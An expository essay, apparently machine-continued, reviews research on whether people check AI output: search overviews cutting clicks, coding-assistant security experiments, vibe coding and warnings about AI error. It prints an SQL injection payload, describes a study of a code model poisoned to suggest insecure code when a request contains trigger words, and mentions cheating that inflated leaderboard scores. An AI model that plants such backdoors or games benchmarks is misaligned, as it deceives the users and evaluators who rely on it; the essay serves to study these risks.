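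A randomised experiment avoids the first problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 US desktop users of Google and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 people, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change to the page or were unsure.

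The extension also recorded which searches would have produced an overview, so it was possible to compare the same kinds of search in both groups:

| Type of search | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced an overview | Searches with no outside click | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no overview | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
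| Google produced no overview | Searches with no outside click | 50% | 47% |

The AI overviews cut clicks to outside sites, excluding advertisements, by about 38%. On searches without an overview, where both groups saw the same kind of page, the small differences between them could be due to chance, so it is unlikely that the groups simply had different habits. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen give slightly revised figures, including a 39.8% drop in clicks, and report that links inside the overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks.

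People do not seem to have made up for this by searching more. Those who saw overviews ran about 98 searches over the two weeks, and those who did not ran about 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups also spent about the same time on each outside site they clicked through to, so there is no sign that the remaining visits were more careful checks.

This experiment is the best evidence that an AI answer reduces how often people consult other sources, but it is weaker evidence about whether they check the answer. When Google shows no summary, many people click on a result just to get an answer. When a summary has already answered the question, a click is more likely to be a check or a search for more detail. Fewer clicks therefore don't show that people became less willing to test a claim.

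The experiment also does not show that AI itself caused the drop in clicks. Google displayed short extracts from web pages long before AI Overviews, and Chapekis and colleagues cite earlier research in which such features reduced clicks. In the experiment, overviews reduced clicks only at the top of the page, where they usually appear. When one appeared lower down, people clicked just as often as when the extension hid it. A human-written summary at the top might have much the same effect.

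It is also unclear whether the lost clicks did any harm. Agarwal and Sen did not measure whether the overviews were right or whether people ended up with correct information. Participants rated the ease of finding information and its quality about the same with and without overviews, but someone who believes a wrong answer may still be satisfied with it. The results also do not separate medical searches from trivial ones, though skipping a click is riskier when looking up a drug dose than an actor's age.

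The overviews reduced clicks more among people who were comfortable using AI tools for information. Hiding the overviews added about 0.28 clicks per search in this group and 0.15 among everyone else. The two groups clicked about equally often when the overviews were hidden, so the difference was not because comfortable users click less in general. The effect was also larger among people over 37. It was somewhat larger among people who trusted AI more, but that difference could be due to chance.

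The experiment did not measure how much people knew about the subjects they searched for, so it cannot show whether overviews reduced clicks more among non-experts.

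## Coding assistants and the security of the code

A coding assistant that offers code implicitly recommends using it, just as a chatbot implicitly recommends accepting its answer. Unlike people who ask factual questions, programmers can run the code to see whether it works, but running it is a poor test of whether it is secure.

Suppose a university's website lets visitors list the students in a subject. The program builds its database query by joining some fixed text to whatever the visitor types. If someone types "physics", the query is:

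```
SELECT * FROM students WHERE major = 'physics'
```

This returns the physics students, as it should. But a visitor can also type `x' OR 'a' = 'a`, and the program will then send the database this query:

```
SELECT * FROM students WHERE major = 'x' OR 'a' = 'a'
```

Since "a" always equals "a", the database returns every student's record. Programmers call this attack SQL injection. The usual fix is to send the visitor's text separately from the query, so that the database treats it only as data. The flawed and fixed versions give the same results for ordinary input, so a programmer who tests only ordinary input won't notice the flaw. In the formula 1 − *q* × *d*, the checking rate *q* can then be 100% while the detection rate *d* is zero.

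### Less secure code and more confidence

The best-known experiment on this is by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*. Of their 47 participants, most of them students, 33 could use an assistant running a 2022 version of OpenAI's Codex model and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. They had up to two hours for a set of programming problems that the researchers had described as security-related. The analysis covers five of them:

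| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but the smaller group had so few people that one person's result changes its percentage by seven points. Perry and colleagues estimated that access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer across all tasks, after adjusting for security classes, student status and years of programming. This estimate fell just short of statistical significance, and no single task showed a significant effect after they corrected for multiple tests.

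For the database task, the paper's text reports that 36% of people with AI wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of people without it, a statistically significant difference. But the categories in the results table add up to about 100% only if the second figure is 21%. In that case, three people without AI made the mistake instead of one, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

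On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Perry and colleagues give the example of insecure encryption code, which its writers rated 3.5 on average with AI and 2.0 without. Only two people without AI seem to have written such code, so this example is much weaker evidence than the overall pattern.

Within the AI group, people who trusted the assistant more wrote less secure code. On the folder task, trust ratings averaged 4.0 among those with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure answers. The gap was similar on the signing task, but only one person with AI solved that task securely. Participants rated their trust after finishing, so noticing mistakes may have lowered it.

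Trust may lead people to skip checks, but some participants did check and still missed the flaw. One received signing code that lacked a line needed to load a library. The participant worked out the problem from the error messages, wrote tests, and submitted the code after it passed. The code was insecure, but the tests checked only whether it worked.

Participants without security experience copied 25.3% of the assistant's outputs into their editor on the database task and 22.4% on the encryption task, compared with 6.7% and 9.2% for participants with security experience. The two groups barely differed on the other three tasks. Copying is only a rough sign of not checking, because someone may paste code into an editor to test it.

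### Experiments that found little or no harm

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which mistakes in handling memory often create security holes. Half had an assistant that suggested the next few lines as they typed. The assistant ran a less powerful Codex model than the one Perry and colleagues used.

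The researchers tested whether the assistant increased severe security bugs per line by more than 10%, the largest increase they had chosen to tolerate. They could rule out an increase that large for functions that compiled (those the computer could translate into a runnable program). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the assisted group had fewer severe bugs per line on average, but the result just missed statistical significance, so the researchers could not rule out an increase above 10%.

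The result looks less favourable to the assistant when bugs are counted per function. Students with the assistant averaged 2.21 severe bugs per function that compiled, compared with 2.09 for students without it. The assisted students also completed more functions, 204 compared with 139, so their programs contained more severe bugs in total. Counting bugs per line makes a long function look safer than a short one with the same number of bugs.

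In both groups, functions that passed the basic tests still contained more than two severe security bugs on average.

The assistant wrote about 34% of the assisted group's code and 36% of its bugs, so its suggestions were about as faulty, line for line, as the students' own code. Sandoval and colleagues also logged which suggestions students accepted. Among the 24 students whose finished code contained one common memory error, the assistant suggested that error 230 times and the students accepted it 53 times. The other 177 suggestions can't all be counted as errors caught, because students could reject a suggestion by continuing to type and may never have read many of them.

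Asare and colleagues (2024) tested GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, with 25 students and professionals. The two tasks, both in C, were a sign-in system and a program for processing transactions. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this study, people with Copilot wrote more secure solutions to the harder problem, and Copilot made no difference on the easier one.

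### An assistant trained to give insecure code

The assistants in the experiments so far wrote code that was sometimes secure and sometimes not, but *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the code is reliably insecure. The researchers "poisoned" a model by training it on insecure examples, so that it would suggest insecure code whenever a request contained certain words, such as "sql query". An attacker could do the same by planting insecure code in public projects that AI companies use for training.

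Thirty professional developers wrote code for encryption, a database query and an internet address look-up. Ten had a poisoned assistant that generated code from a written request, ten had a poisoned one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had neither. The researchers looked for four flaws:

| Flaw | No assistant | Line completion | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44% | 80% | 100% |
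| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 30% | 80% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Injection of system commands | 20% | 50% | 70% |

Nearly everyone made the SQL injection mistake without an assistant, so the poisoned assistants' bad advice made no measurable difference to how often it occurred.

Twelve of the developers worked mainly in cybersecurity, so the results for individuals allow a rough comparison by expertise. This table gives the share of the possible flaws that each group left in its code:

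| | No assistant | Line completion | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security specialists (4 in each group) | 56% | 81% | 75% |
| Other developers (6 in each group) | 32% | 46% | 92% |

Among developers who weren't cybersecurity specialists, flaws were 60 points more common with code generation than with no assistant, compared with 19 points among specialists. That fits the idea that non-experts are more vulnerable. But with line completion, the gap was larger for specialists (25 points) than for the other developers (14 points). The specialists also did worse without any assistant, which suggests either that the groups are too small to compare or that working in cybersecurity does not mean someone writes secure code.

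Oh and colleagues also watched how the developers worked. Most of those with line completion began by searching the web for code, while most of those with code generation used the assistant instead. The code generation group skimmed the generated code, mainly for its logic. Four of them were not confident that they understood it and checked only that it did what the task required. This is some of the best evidence that an assistant can replace a search for other sources, but the researchers did not count each group's searches or checks.

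Some of the caution had little to do with security. One specialist rejected the assistant's code for two tasks because he was unsure it would work, and said he would happily use suggested code from a tool he knew to be reliable.

In a separate survey of 238 people, mostly students, only 12% said they often trusted code from such generators, and none said they always did. Those who distrusted it mostly said that the code contained errors or did not meet their needs, and only three people mentioned security. Respondents who reported security experience trusted coding assistants more than the others did. Oh and colleagues suggest that this group felt able to catch mistakes, but scores on a short security quiz were not significantly related to trust.

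### Why the early results disagree

| Study | Participants | How the assistant worked | Main task | Result for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47 | Wrote code on request | Five short tasks, mostly Python | Worse on four tasks |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 | Completed code during typing | One longer C program | Little difference |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 | Copilot | Two C programs | Better on the harder one |
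| Oh and colleagues | 30 | Both kinds, poisoned | Three short Python tasks | Worse on most flaws |

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. To encrypt text safely, a programmer has to know which methods are still secure, and a model trained on old public code may suggest one that isn't. Many of the bugs in the C shopping list came from forgetting to test for bad input, which students working without AI also did. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, the C task was the only one on which people with AI did not do worse.

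The type of assistant may also matter. Assistants that write whole solutions on request give people a reason to skip the web search, and the two experiments that found harm used this type. Oh and colleagues tested both this type and line completion, and found less harm from line completion. However, developers who copied code from the web often didn't trigger the poisoned suggestions, so the difference may depend more on how often people saw the bad code than on how carefully they checked it.

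Perry and colleagues found more harm than *Lost at C* did, even though they tested a more capable model, so a weaker model cannot explain the difference. Scoring may explain part of it. Perry and colleagues counted an answer as secure only if it had no security mistakes, while *Lost at C* counted bugs per line. An assistant that adds one mistake to an otherwise sound answer looks much worse on the first measure. Both experiments had few participants, so some of the difference could also be due to chance.

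### Gemini and developers with different experience

Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment, available by 2026. They recruited 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork to write part of a website where users register, log in and manage a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version, Gemini Advanced, which launched in 2024. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security.

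They scored the 138 working programs from 0 to 5, with one point for safe password storage and one for protection against each of four common weaknesses, including SQL injection. These are the average scores:

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| No security experience | 1.80 | 2.12 | 2.68 |
| Security experience | 1.81 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

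The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant overall. Gemini may still have had an effect, since the averages rise from left to right and the gap between paid Gemini and no AI was close to significant. The comparison also excludes programs that did not work. Twelve of the 53 people with free Gemini submitted one, compared with six people without AI and three with paid Gemini.

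Paid Gemini was associated with a gain of 0.88 points for people without security experience and 0.19 points for people with it. If AI harmed non-experts most, one would expect the opposite. But Jost and colleagues did not test the difference between the two gains. Judging by the averages and variances they report, a difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

"No security experience" is also a loose category. It covered working Python developers who reported no course, job or project in security, and a single course was enough to count as experience. These developers could still read and test the code.

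Most of the benefit came from safer password storage. Without AI, 40% of programs stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% with free Gemini and 20% with paid Gemini. SQL injection was also less common with AI. But in all three groups, at least 93% of programs had no protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send commands to another site. Only four people mentioned taking measures against it. A developer who has never heard of an attack is unlikely to ask the AI about it or test for it.

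Developers who had programmed for longer also tended to write more secure code, but the paper gives two figures for the size of the effect. For each increase of one standard deviation (about five years), the odds ratio is 1.43 in the text and 1.23 in the results table. If a developer had a 30% chance of earning a given point, the first figure would raise it to 38% and the second to about 35%. Both figures are statistically significant.

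Jost and colleagues' estimates don't clearly support their conclusion that Gemini cannot fully substitute for programming experience. The odds ratio for paid Gemini compared with no AI is 1.54. Taken at face value, that is equivalent to about six years of programming experience using the figure for experience in the paper's text, or ten using the one in its table. The Gemini estimate is uncertain, so the true effect could easily be much smaller, but the results do not show that experience matters more.

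Because participants worked remotely, the researchers saw only the submitted code. Many participants said they had checked Gemini's suggestions against their own knowledge or other sources, but the researchers had no record of how often they did. Gemini made little difference to confidence: all three groups rated the security of their own work at a little over 5 on a seven-point scale, although their programs earned fewer than half the available points.

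### When nobody writes secure code

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment with 44 professional Java developers. Each developer did one task with Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a Gmail inbox with the user's permission. The researchers told the developers that both function and security would be evaluated.

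Copilot helped developers a great deal to get their programs to work. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot wrote a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. But none of the solutions to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

This result shows little about whether Copilot made security better or worse. If everyone fails without help, an assistant can't increase the number who fail. The individual mistakes are not much more informative, because most were either universal or very rare. For example, nobody verified that the server's name matched its certificate, a check that stops an attacker from posing as the server. Outdated or unspecified encryption standards appeared in 19 of the 22 solutions without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it.

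Only seven developers mentioned security in their prompts to the assistant, and five had copied the wording from the task. One of the other two asked Copilot to review the finished Gmail code and received several recommendations, including encrypting stored credentials, but stopped without acting on them. The other asked it to "double check" the connection code, and Copilot fixed a serious mistake it had made.

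Mousavi and colleagues found that asking Copilot to review its own code could help, although this is not independent verification. They reopened 38 of the developers' conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code using security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption standards and 42% of the missing server-name checks. On the Gmail task, however, it did not mention several flaws that every program had.

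Developers were as confident with Copilot as without it. In both conditions, they agreed that they had solved the task securely in 31 of 44 cases. They acknowledged that their code was insecure in eight cases without Copilot and three with it, but this difference was not significant. The rise in confidence that Perry and colleagues reported may therefore depend on the task or the people. It could also depend on the comparison, because more than half of the developers who did the Gmail task without Copilot did not get a fully working program, which may have lowered their confidence.

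### What engineers did while the researchers watched

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, came closer to studying checking directly. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them use an assistant running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers chose between adding a feature, starting a new project and fixing a bug, and none of the instructions mentioned security.

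Only two of the 14 caught security problems that the instructions hadn't mentioned. One, an engineer with about two years of experience, checked independently and noticed that the AI's code for updating user profiles took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could have edited someone else's profile by sending that person's ID. The other relied on the AI, asking it whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a type of attack he had not considered.

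Most of the engineers left security out of their first prompt, even though they had just discussed it in the interview and several had described careful habits, such as treating the AI as a junior colleague whose work needs review. The paper gives inconsistent counts, reporting in one place that none of the 14 mentioned security and in another that 12 did not.

Bappy and colleagues argue that AI leads engineers to think about security when they review code rather than when they write it. One engineer admitted that with AI tools "security considerations take a backseat in my head". But every engineer in the coding sessions had an assistant, so we can't tell how many problems they would have caught without one. Some may also have taken less care because the code was for a study, and one said he wouldn't have been satisfied with the same result at work.

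Neither years of work experience nor having learned to program before AI tools became common predicted which engineers caught a problem. But only two of the 14 people did, and they were all doing different tasks, so such a pattern would have been hard to detect even if it existed. Bappy and colleagues think specific security knowledge and the habit of asking about security mattered more, which is plausible but based on the same two people.

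### Better code with less checking

Most of these experiments recorded the final code and how confident people were in it. They seldom recorded whether people had looked for evidence that the code was secure. This matters because code can become more secure while people check less. Suppose that a share *p* of programs contain a flaw when first written. After checking, a share *p* × (1 − *q* × *d*) still do. This table uses invented numbers:

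| | Flawed when written | Share checked | Flaws found by a check | Flawed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 60% | 50% | 20% | 54% |
| Novice with AI | 30% | None | – | 30% |
| Expert alone | 20% | 100% | 80% | 4% |
| Expert with AI | 30% | 50% | 80% | 18% |

The novice stops checking and still ends up with much safer code, because the AI writes better code than the novice and the novice's checks found little. The expert checks half as often and ends up with worse code.

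The higher scores of the Gemini users without security experience are consistent with this pattern, but also with those people checking as much as ever. As models improve, *p* should fall and novices' code should get better whether or not they check. The remaining flaws can still be serious, because an attacker may need only one gap. Even with paid Gemini, developers without security experience missed an average of 2.3 of the five protections.

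People without AI often look things up to get an answer rather than to check one, but programmers who do this may learn about a security risk along the way. In the folder task, some of the people who wrote secure answers had found the right method while searching the web. An assistant that makes the search unnecessary also removes the chance of coming across a warning.

Mousavi and colleagues recorded the screens of all their participants, who each worked once with Copilot and once without. Researchers could use these recordings to count the documentation pages the participants opened and the security tests they ran. The counts would show whether these developers, all of whom could read the code, checked less when they had an assistant.

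## How people who cannot program check AI-written software

Many people who now make software with AI cannot read code, unlike the programmers in the coding experiments. They describe the program they want in ordinary language, run what the AI produces, and tell the AI to fix whatever goes wrong. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this practice "vibe coding" in 2025. Professional programmers sometimes work this way too, but they can read the code if something worries them.

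### A working screen as approval

Suppose the owner of a small website asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, to build a login page. The agent reports that the page is finished. The owner tries the right password and then a wrong one, and the page responds correctly both times.

The agent's report is an explicit verdict, so it counts as approval. The working page is harder to classify. It is evidence, independent of the agent's report, that people can log in, but it is hardly any evidence that the page is secure. An owner who expects faulty software to crash or show an error may still take a smooth test as a sign that nothing is wrong. The absence of an error message then acts as approval, as the absence of alerts did in the prescribing experiment.

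Seriously flawed code can produce both signals. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rebuilt a feature for importing archives. The agent wrote its own tests, fixed a bug they exposed, and extended them from 27 checks to 33. It could truthfully have reported that its tests passed, and the feature also passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests. But the feature failed all four security tests, because an uploaded file could control which code the program loaded.

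Some agents are better than others at checking for risks that are not mentioned in the request. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on tasks where both had produced working code. The model with the worse security record was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for these unmentioned risks.

### What 162 vibe coders reported

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals. The non-developers reported no formal training or professional experience in programming. The novices had done tutorials, courses or small projects, and the professionals had written, maintained or reviewed code in a job or in research.

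All three groups had similar views of the code. They rated six statements about its quality, and no difference between the groups was statistically significant. This table gives the median answers to one of those statements and five about checking, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement, in short | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code looks correct but hides problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
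| I run AI code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I trust AI code I don't fully understand | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The experience groups differed significantly only in the last two rows, and those differences are modest. Experience group accounted for 4.5% of the variation in answers about prompting again and 6.8% of the variation in answers about giving up.

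Respondents were also asked separately how often they checked AI code before using it. About 45% of professionals said "always", and about 45% of novices said "often". Non-developers tended to give less frequent answers and were the only group in which anyone said "never". The overall difference was significant, but it is hard to reconcile with the second row of the table, where the groups gave similar answers to nearly the same question.

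The label "non-developer" is also imprecise. In this group, 46% said they never coded without AI, so more than half apparently did at least a little. Fawzy and colleagues could match 96 people to their answers from a month earlier. Of these, 26% had put themselves in a different group the first time, though only one had moved between non-developer and professional.

Hours of coding without AI were a better predictor of checking than experience group. Experience group no longer had a significant effect in a regression that also included those hours, hours of vibe coding, and time since starting to vibe code. Each step up the six-category scale for coding without AI was associated with 15% higher odds of more frequent checking (95% confidence interval 1% to 31%). The odds would roughly double from the bottom of the scale to the top.

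Expertise may still matter, because time spent coding without AI is itself a measure of expertise. The estimate for professionals was also too imprecise to rule out an effect. Their odds of checking more often were 1.40 times those of non-developers, with an interval from 0.83 to 2.34.

Differences in what people were making could also explain part of the pattern. Among professionals, 69% used vibe coding for work, compared with 28% of non-developers, who more often used it for hobbies. A flaw in a hobby project usually does less harm, so the cost-benefit rule justifies less checking. The regression did not adjust for these differences.

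All of these answers are self-reports, and people may mean different things by "checking". Always checking may mean reading every line to a professional and clicking every button to a non-developer. Professionals may also exaggerate their care, as some of the engineers Bappy and colleagues watched seem to have done.

### Handing the check back to the AI

An earlier review used people's own accounts instead of a questionnaire. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, collected 101 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources, and extracted 518 descriptions of vibe coding. Of these, 132 concerned quality checks:

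| Practice | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Skipping tests and review | 48 (36%) |
| Testing or editing by hand | 38 (29%) |
| Trusting the code without checking | 24 (18%) |
| Asking the AI to check its own work | 13 (10%) |
| Prompting again instead of debugging | 6 (5%) |
| Running the code to see if it works | 2 (2%) |
| Giving up in confusion | 1 (1%) |

These are shares of accounts, not of people, and some came from writers commenting on what others did. The selection rules also favoured careless practice. The reviewers counted little or no testing as one sign that a source described vibe coding, and they excluded experienced developers who had reviewed their code critically. The 36% therefore does not measure how common it is to skip checks.

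People probably ask the AI to check its own work more often than the 10% figure indicates. In the survey, the median respondent in every group agreed that they do this. Someone who cannot read code may see no other way to review it, and may treat the AI's reply as a second approval.

An AI's review of its own code has some value even though it isn't independent. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review flawed code that they had just written. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. But the user has to ask for the review, and a clean report would have been wrong in the other 30%. The software company Salesforce likewise reports, in introducing its benchmark *VIBEPASS*, that models with near-perfect scores for writing code struggle to find and fix subtle bugs.

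Missed flaws can also spread as a program grows. Sun and colleagues had agents add a web application to a project that already contained others. The share of correct and secure results was 7.8 percentage points lower when the existing applications were insecure than when they were secure, although the agents had no need to look at the existing code. A vibe coder who misses a flaw in the first feature may therefore end up with more flaws in later ones.

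### Professionals who keep control

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, surveyed 99 experienced developers and watched 13 others use coding agents on their own tasks. Nine of the 13 worked within their expertise and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Another wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly for explanations.

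The other three were working on unfamiliar tasks. They let the agent lead and did not necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions and the program's behaviour closely. Two refused extra software packages that the agent tried to install. One of the two, an engineer with five years' experience, was building a login system and checked it on screen, much as the website owner would.

This suggests that even professionals fall back on watching the program run when they know less about the task. The evidence is weak because the comparison rests on three people, and the paper is inconsistent about whether one of the nine was familiar with the task. All 13 knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful.

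The title of Huang and colleagues' paper overstates the contrast between professionals and amateurs. The 2026 survey included 54 professionals who said they vibe code, and more than half of them did not say they always check. Respondents to Huang and colleagues' own survey said they modified the agent's code about half the time on average, although they may have read more than they changed.

### How often working code is insecure

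The risk of judging software by running it depends on how often working code has hidden flaws. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* using SusVibes, a benchmark they first released in December 2025. Its 186 tasks come from real open-source projects in which a human programmer once wrote a feature insecurely and someone later fixed it. An AI agent gets the project with the feature removed, along with a request that describes only what the feature should do. One set of tests then checks whether the agent's code works, and another checks whether it is secure.

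The agent that produced the most working code, running Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 57% of the tasks. Only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and were secure, so 79.3% of its working code was insecure. One task was to write a function that checks passwords. The agent's version skipped the slow part of the check when an account had no usable password, so it responded faster than it did for a username that didn't exist. An attacker could work out which usernames were real by timing the responses. The owner of a login page could sign in repeatedly without noticing this flaw.

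Later models often write more working code, but their security results are mixed. Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security tools, maintains a leaderboard based on an extended version of SusVibes. It published results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and Hyrax (2026), another software vendor, relays the June result for GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues' newer benchmark, published in October, has 450 tasks in seven languages:

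| Model | Benchmark | Works | Works and is secure | Working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SusVibes | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | Extended SusVibes | 62.6% | 17.3% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Extended SusVibes | 84.4% | 7.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | Extended SusVibes | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Wu and colleagues | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with a security reminder | Wu and colleagues | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |

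In Wu and colleagues' main test, the best of the six agents, which ran Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure on 25.1% of tasks. The model's successor, Fable 5.1, has since ranked first for both function and security on Endor Labs' leaderboard. Some caution about the leaderboard's scores is warranted because Endor Labs found that cheating and scoring errors had inflated some of them and had to re-evaluate the results.

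People who judge software by running it could accept more insecure code as models improve. Claude 4 Sonnet produced working but insecure code on about 45% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on about 61%. Claude 4 Sonnet's other failures would often have been visible on the screen. This applies only if people request the same features and their requests are as risky as those in the benchmark.

Ordinary requests are probably safer than those in the two benchmarks, because both use features that programmers have already got wrong at least once, and Wu and colleagues chose difficult cases. For the same reason, neither benchmark shows that AI writes less secure code than people do. *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (Mawson, 2026) reports a survey of more than 9,000 actual open-source applications generated by AI, which found at least one vulnerability in nine out of ten. That figure also needs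 a comparison with human-written software, since large programs written by people often contain a vulnerability too.

The reminder in the last row of the table was a single sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. It nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure, working solutions, but barely helped one of the other three models tested. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had an AI build six web applications twice, with and without a list of security requirements. The list reduced confirmed flaws from 51 to 24. Only manual testing revealed the most severe flaw in the study, so a non-programmer who relied on an automatic scanner would have missed it.

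### Lack of will or lack of means

Non-programmers may check AI-written software little because the AI's approval makes them less willing to, or because they were never able to. Most of them would not have written a program without AI, so they have no earlier rate of checking that approval could have lowered.

The survey better fits the explanation that non-developers lack the means to check. They were as wary of AI code as professionals were, but more likely to give up because they couldn't understand it. Skipping checks may even be reasonable if those checks would rarely find anything. However, the survey asked about AI code in general, and someone who believes that such code often has hidden problems can still trust a page they have just seen working.

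Being unable to read code cannot fully explain why non-programmers don't check AI-written software, because many professionals who can read code don't always check it either. Non-programmers also have more ways to check than they may realise. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) is an account by a non-programmer who wrote a specification for an app that manages school trips, tested the app and had the AI correct its bugs. She knew how school trips work, so she could tell when the app got something wrong.

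That kind of knowledge can also help with security. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents succeeded in under 1% of attempts at keeping a program from revealing data it should have withheld, partly because the request didn't specify which data was private. A shop owner knows that one customer shouldn't see another's orders, and can test the shop's website by logging in as one customer and trying to open another's orders. But the owner has to think of trying this, and many leaks don't show on the screen.

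An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would give non-programmers an AI-built app with known flaws. The agent would tell a random half of them that the app was finished and tested, and would hand it to the rest without comment. A random half of each group would also get instructions for a simple test, such as the one with two customers. Everyone could request a free expert review, but would have to wait a short time for it.

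| Observation | If approval lowers the wish to check | If people lack the means |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes no announcement | More people check | Little changes |
| People receive a simple test | Many ignore it after the announcement | Most use it, with or without the announcement |
| People can request an expert review | Fewer do so after the announcement | Most do so, with or without the announcement |

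Both explanations could be true. The announcement might make no difference to people without a test, because they were hardly checking anyway, but a large difference to people who have one. The results of a study of only people without a test could therefore make approval look harmless when it isn't.

The same experiment could test whether people treat a working screen as approval. Some participants would see a harmless visible fault, such as a misaligned button, in an otherwise identical app. If they requested more security reviews than the others, the screen without the fault must have reassured people about flaws it could not reveal.

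## What makes people check more

The simplest way to make people check an AI's approval is to warn them that it may be wrong, but a warning can also make them reject good advice. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right nine times out of ten. A suspicious user who overrules it at random makes nine mistakes for every one they avoid. Researchers therefore need to measure how much a warning increases rejection of both wrong and right advice. Better checking should increase only rejection of wrong advice, whereas general distrust increases both.

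### Warnings before the task

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. They classified each image as positive or negative, depending on which colour was more common. An AI's answer appeared above each of 60 images. It was wrong on ten, which all had the same 60/40 mix of colours. The researchers then had participants classify 25 more images without the AI, to see whether they would repeat its mistake.

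In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third saw no figure. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, everyone who worked with an AI read that such systems can help reduce human error. Half of them also read that the systems can be biased or make wrong recommendations. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI.

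This table gives the error rates on the kind of image that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment | What participants read | With the AI's wrong advice | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| First | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
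| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | Worked without AI | 4% (no advice) | 6% |

When the AI was right, every group that used it made errors on only 1% to 2% of images, so the warnings did almost no harm. But the correct answer was easy to see, since people without AI made errors on only 4% of images. To reject correct advice, people would have had to go against what they could see. Warnings could do much more harm in a task where people can't tell good advice from bad.

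The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment but barely in the third, where the difference while the AI was on was not significant. Across both experiments, warned participants made errors on about 24% of the images with wrong advice, compared with about 32% for unwarned participants.

Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning stopped people from carrying the AI's mistake into their own later decisions. After the AI was turned off, only unwarned participants did significantly worse than the group that had never used it. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

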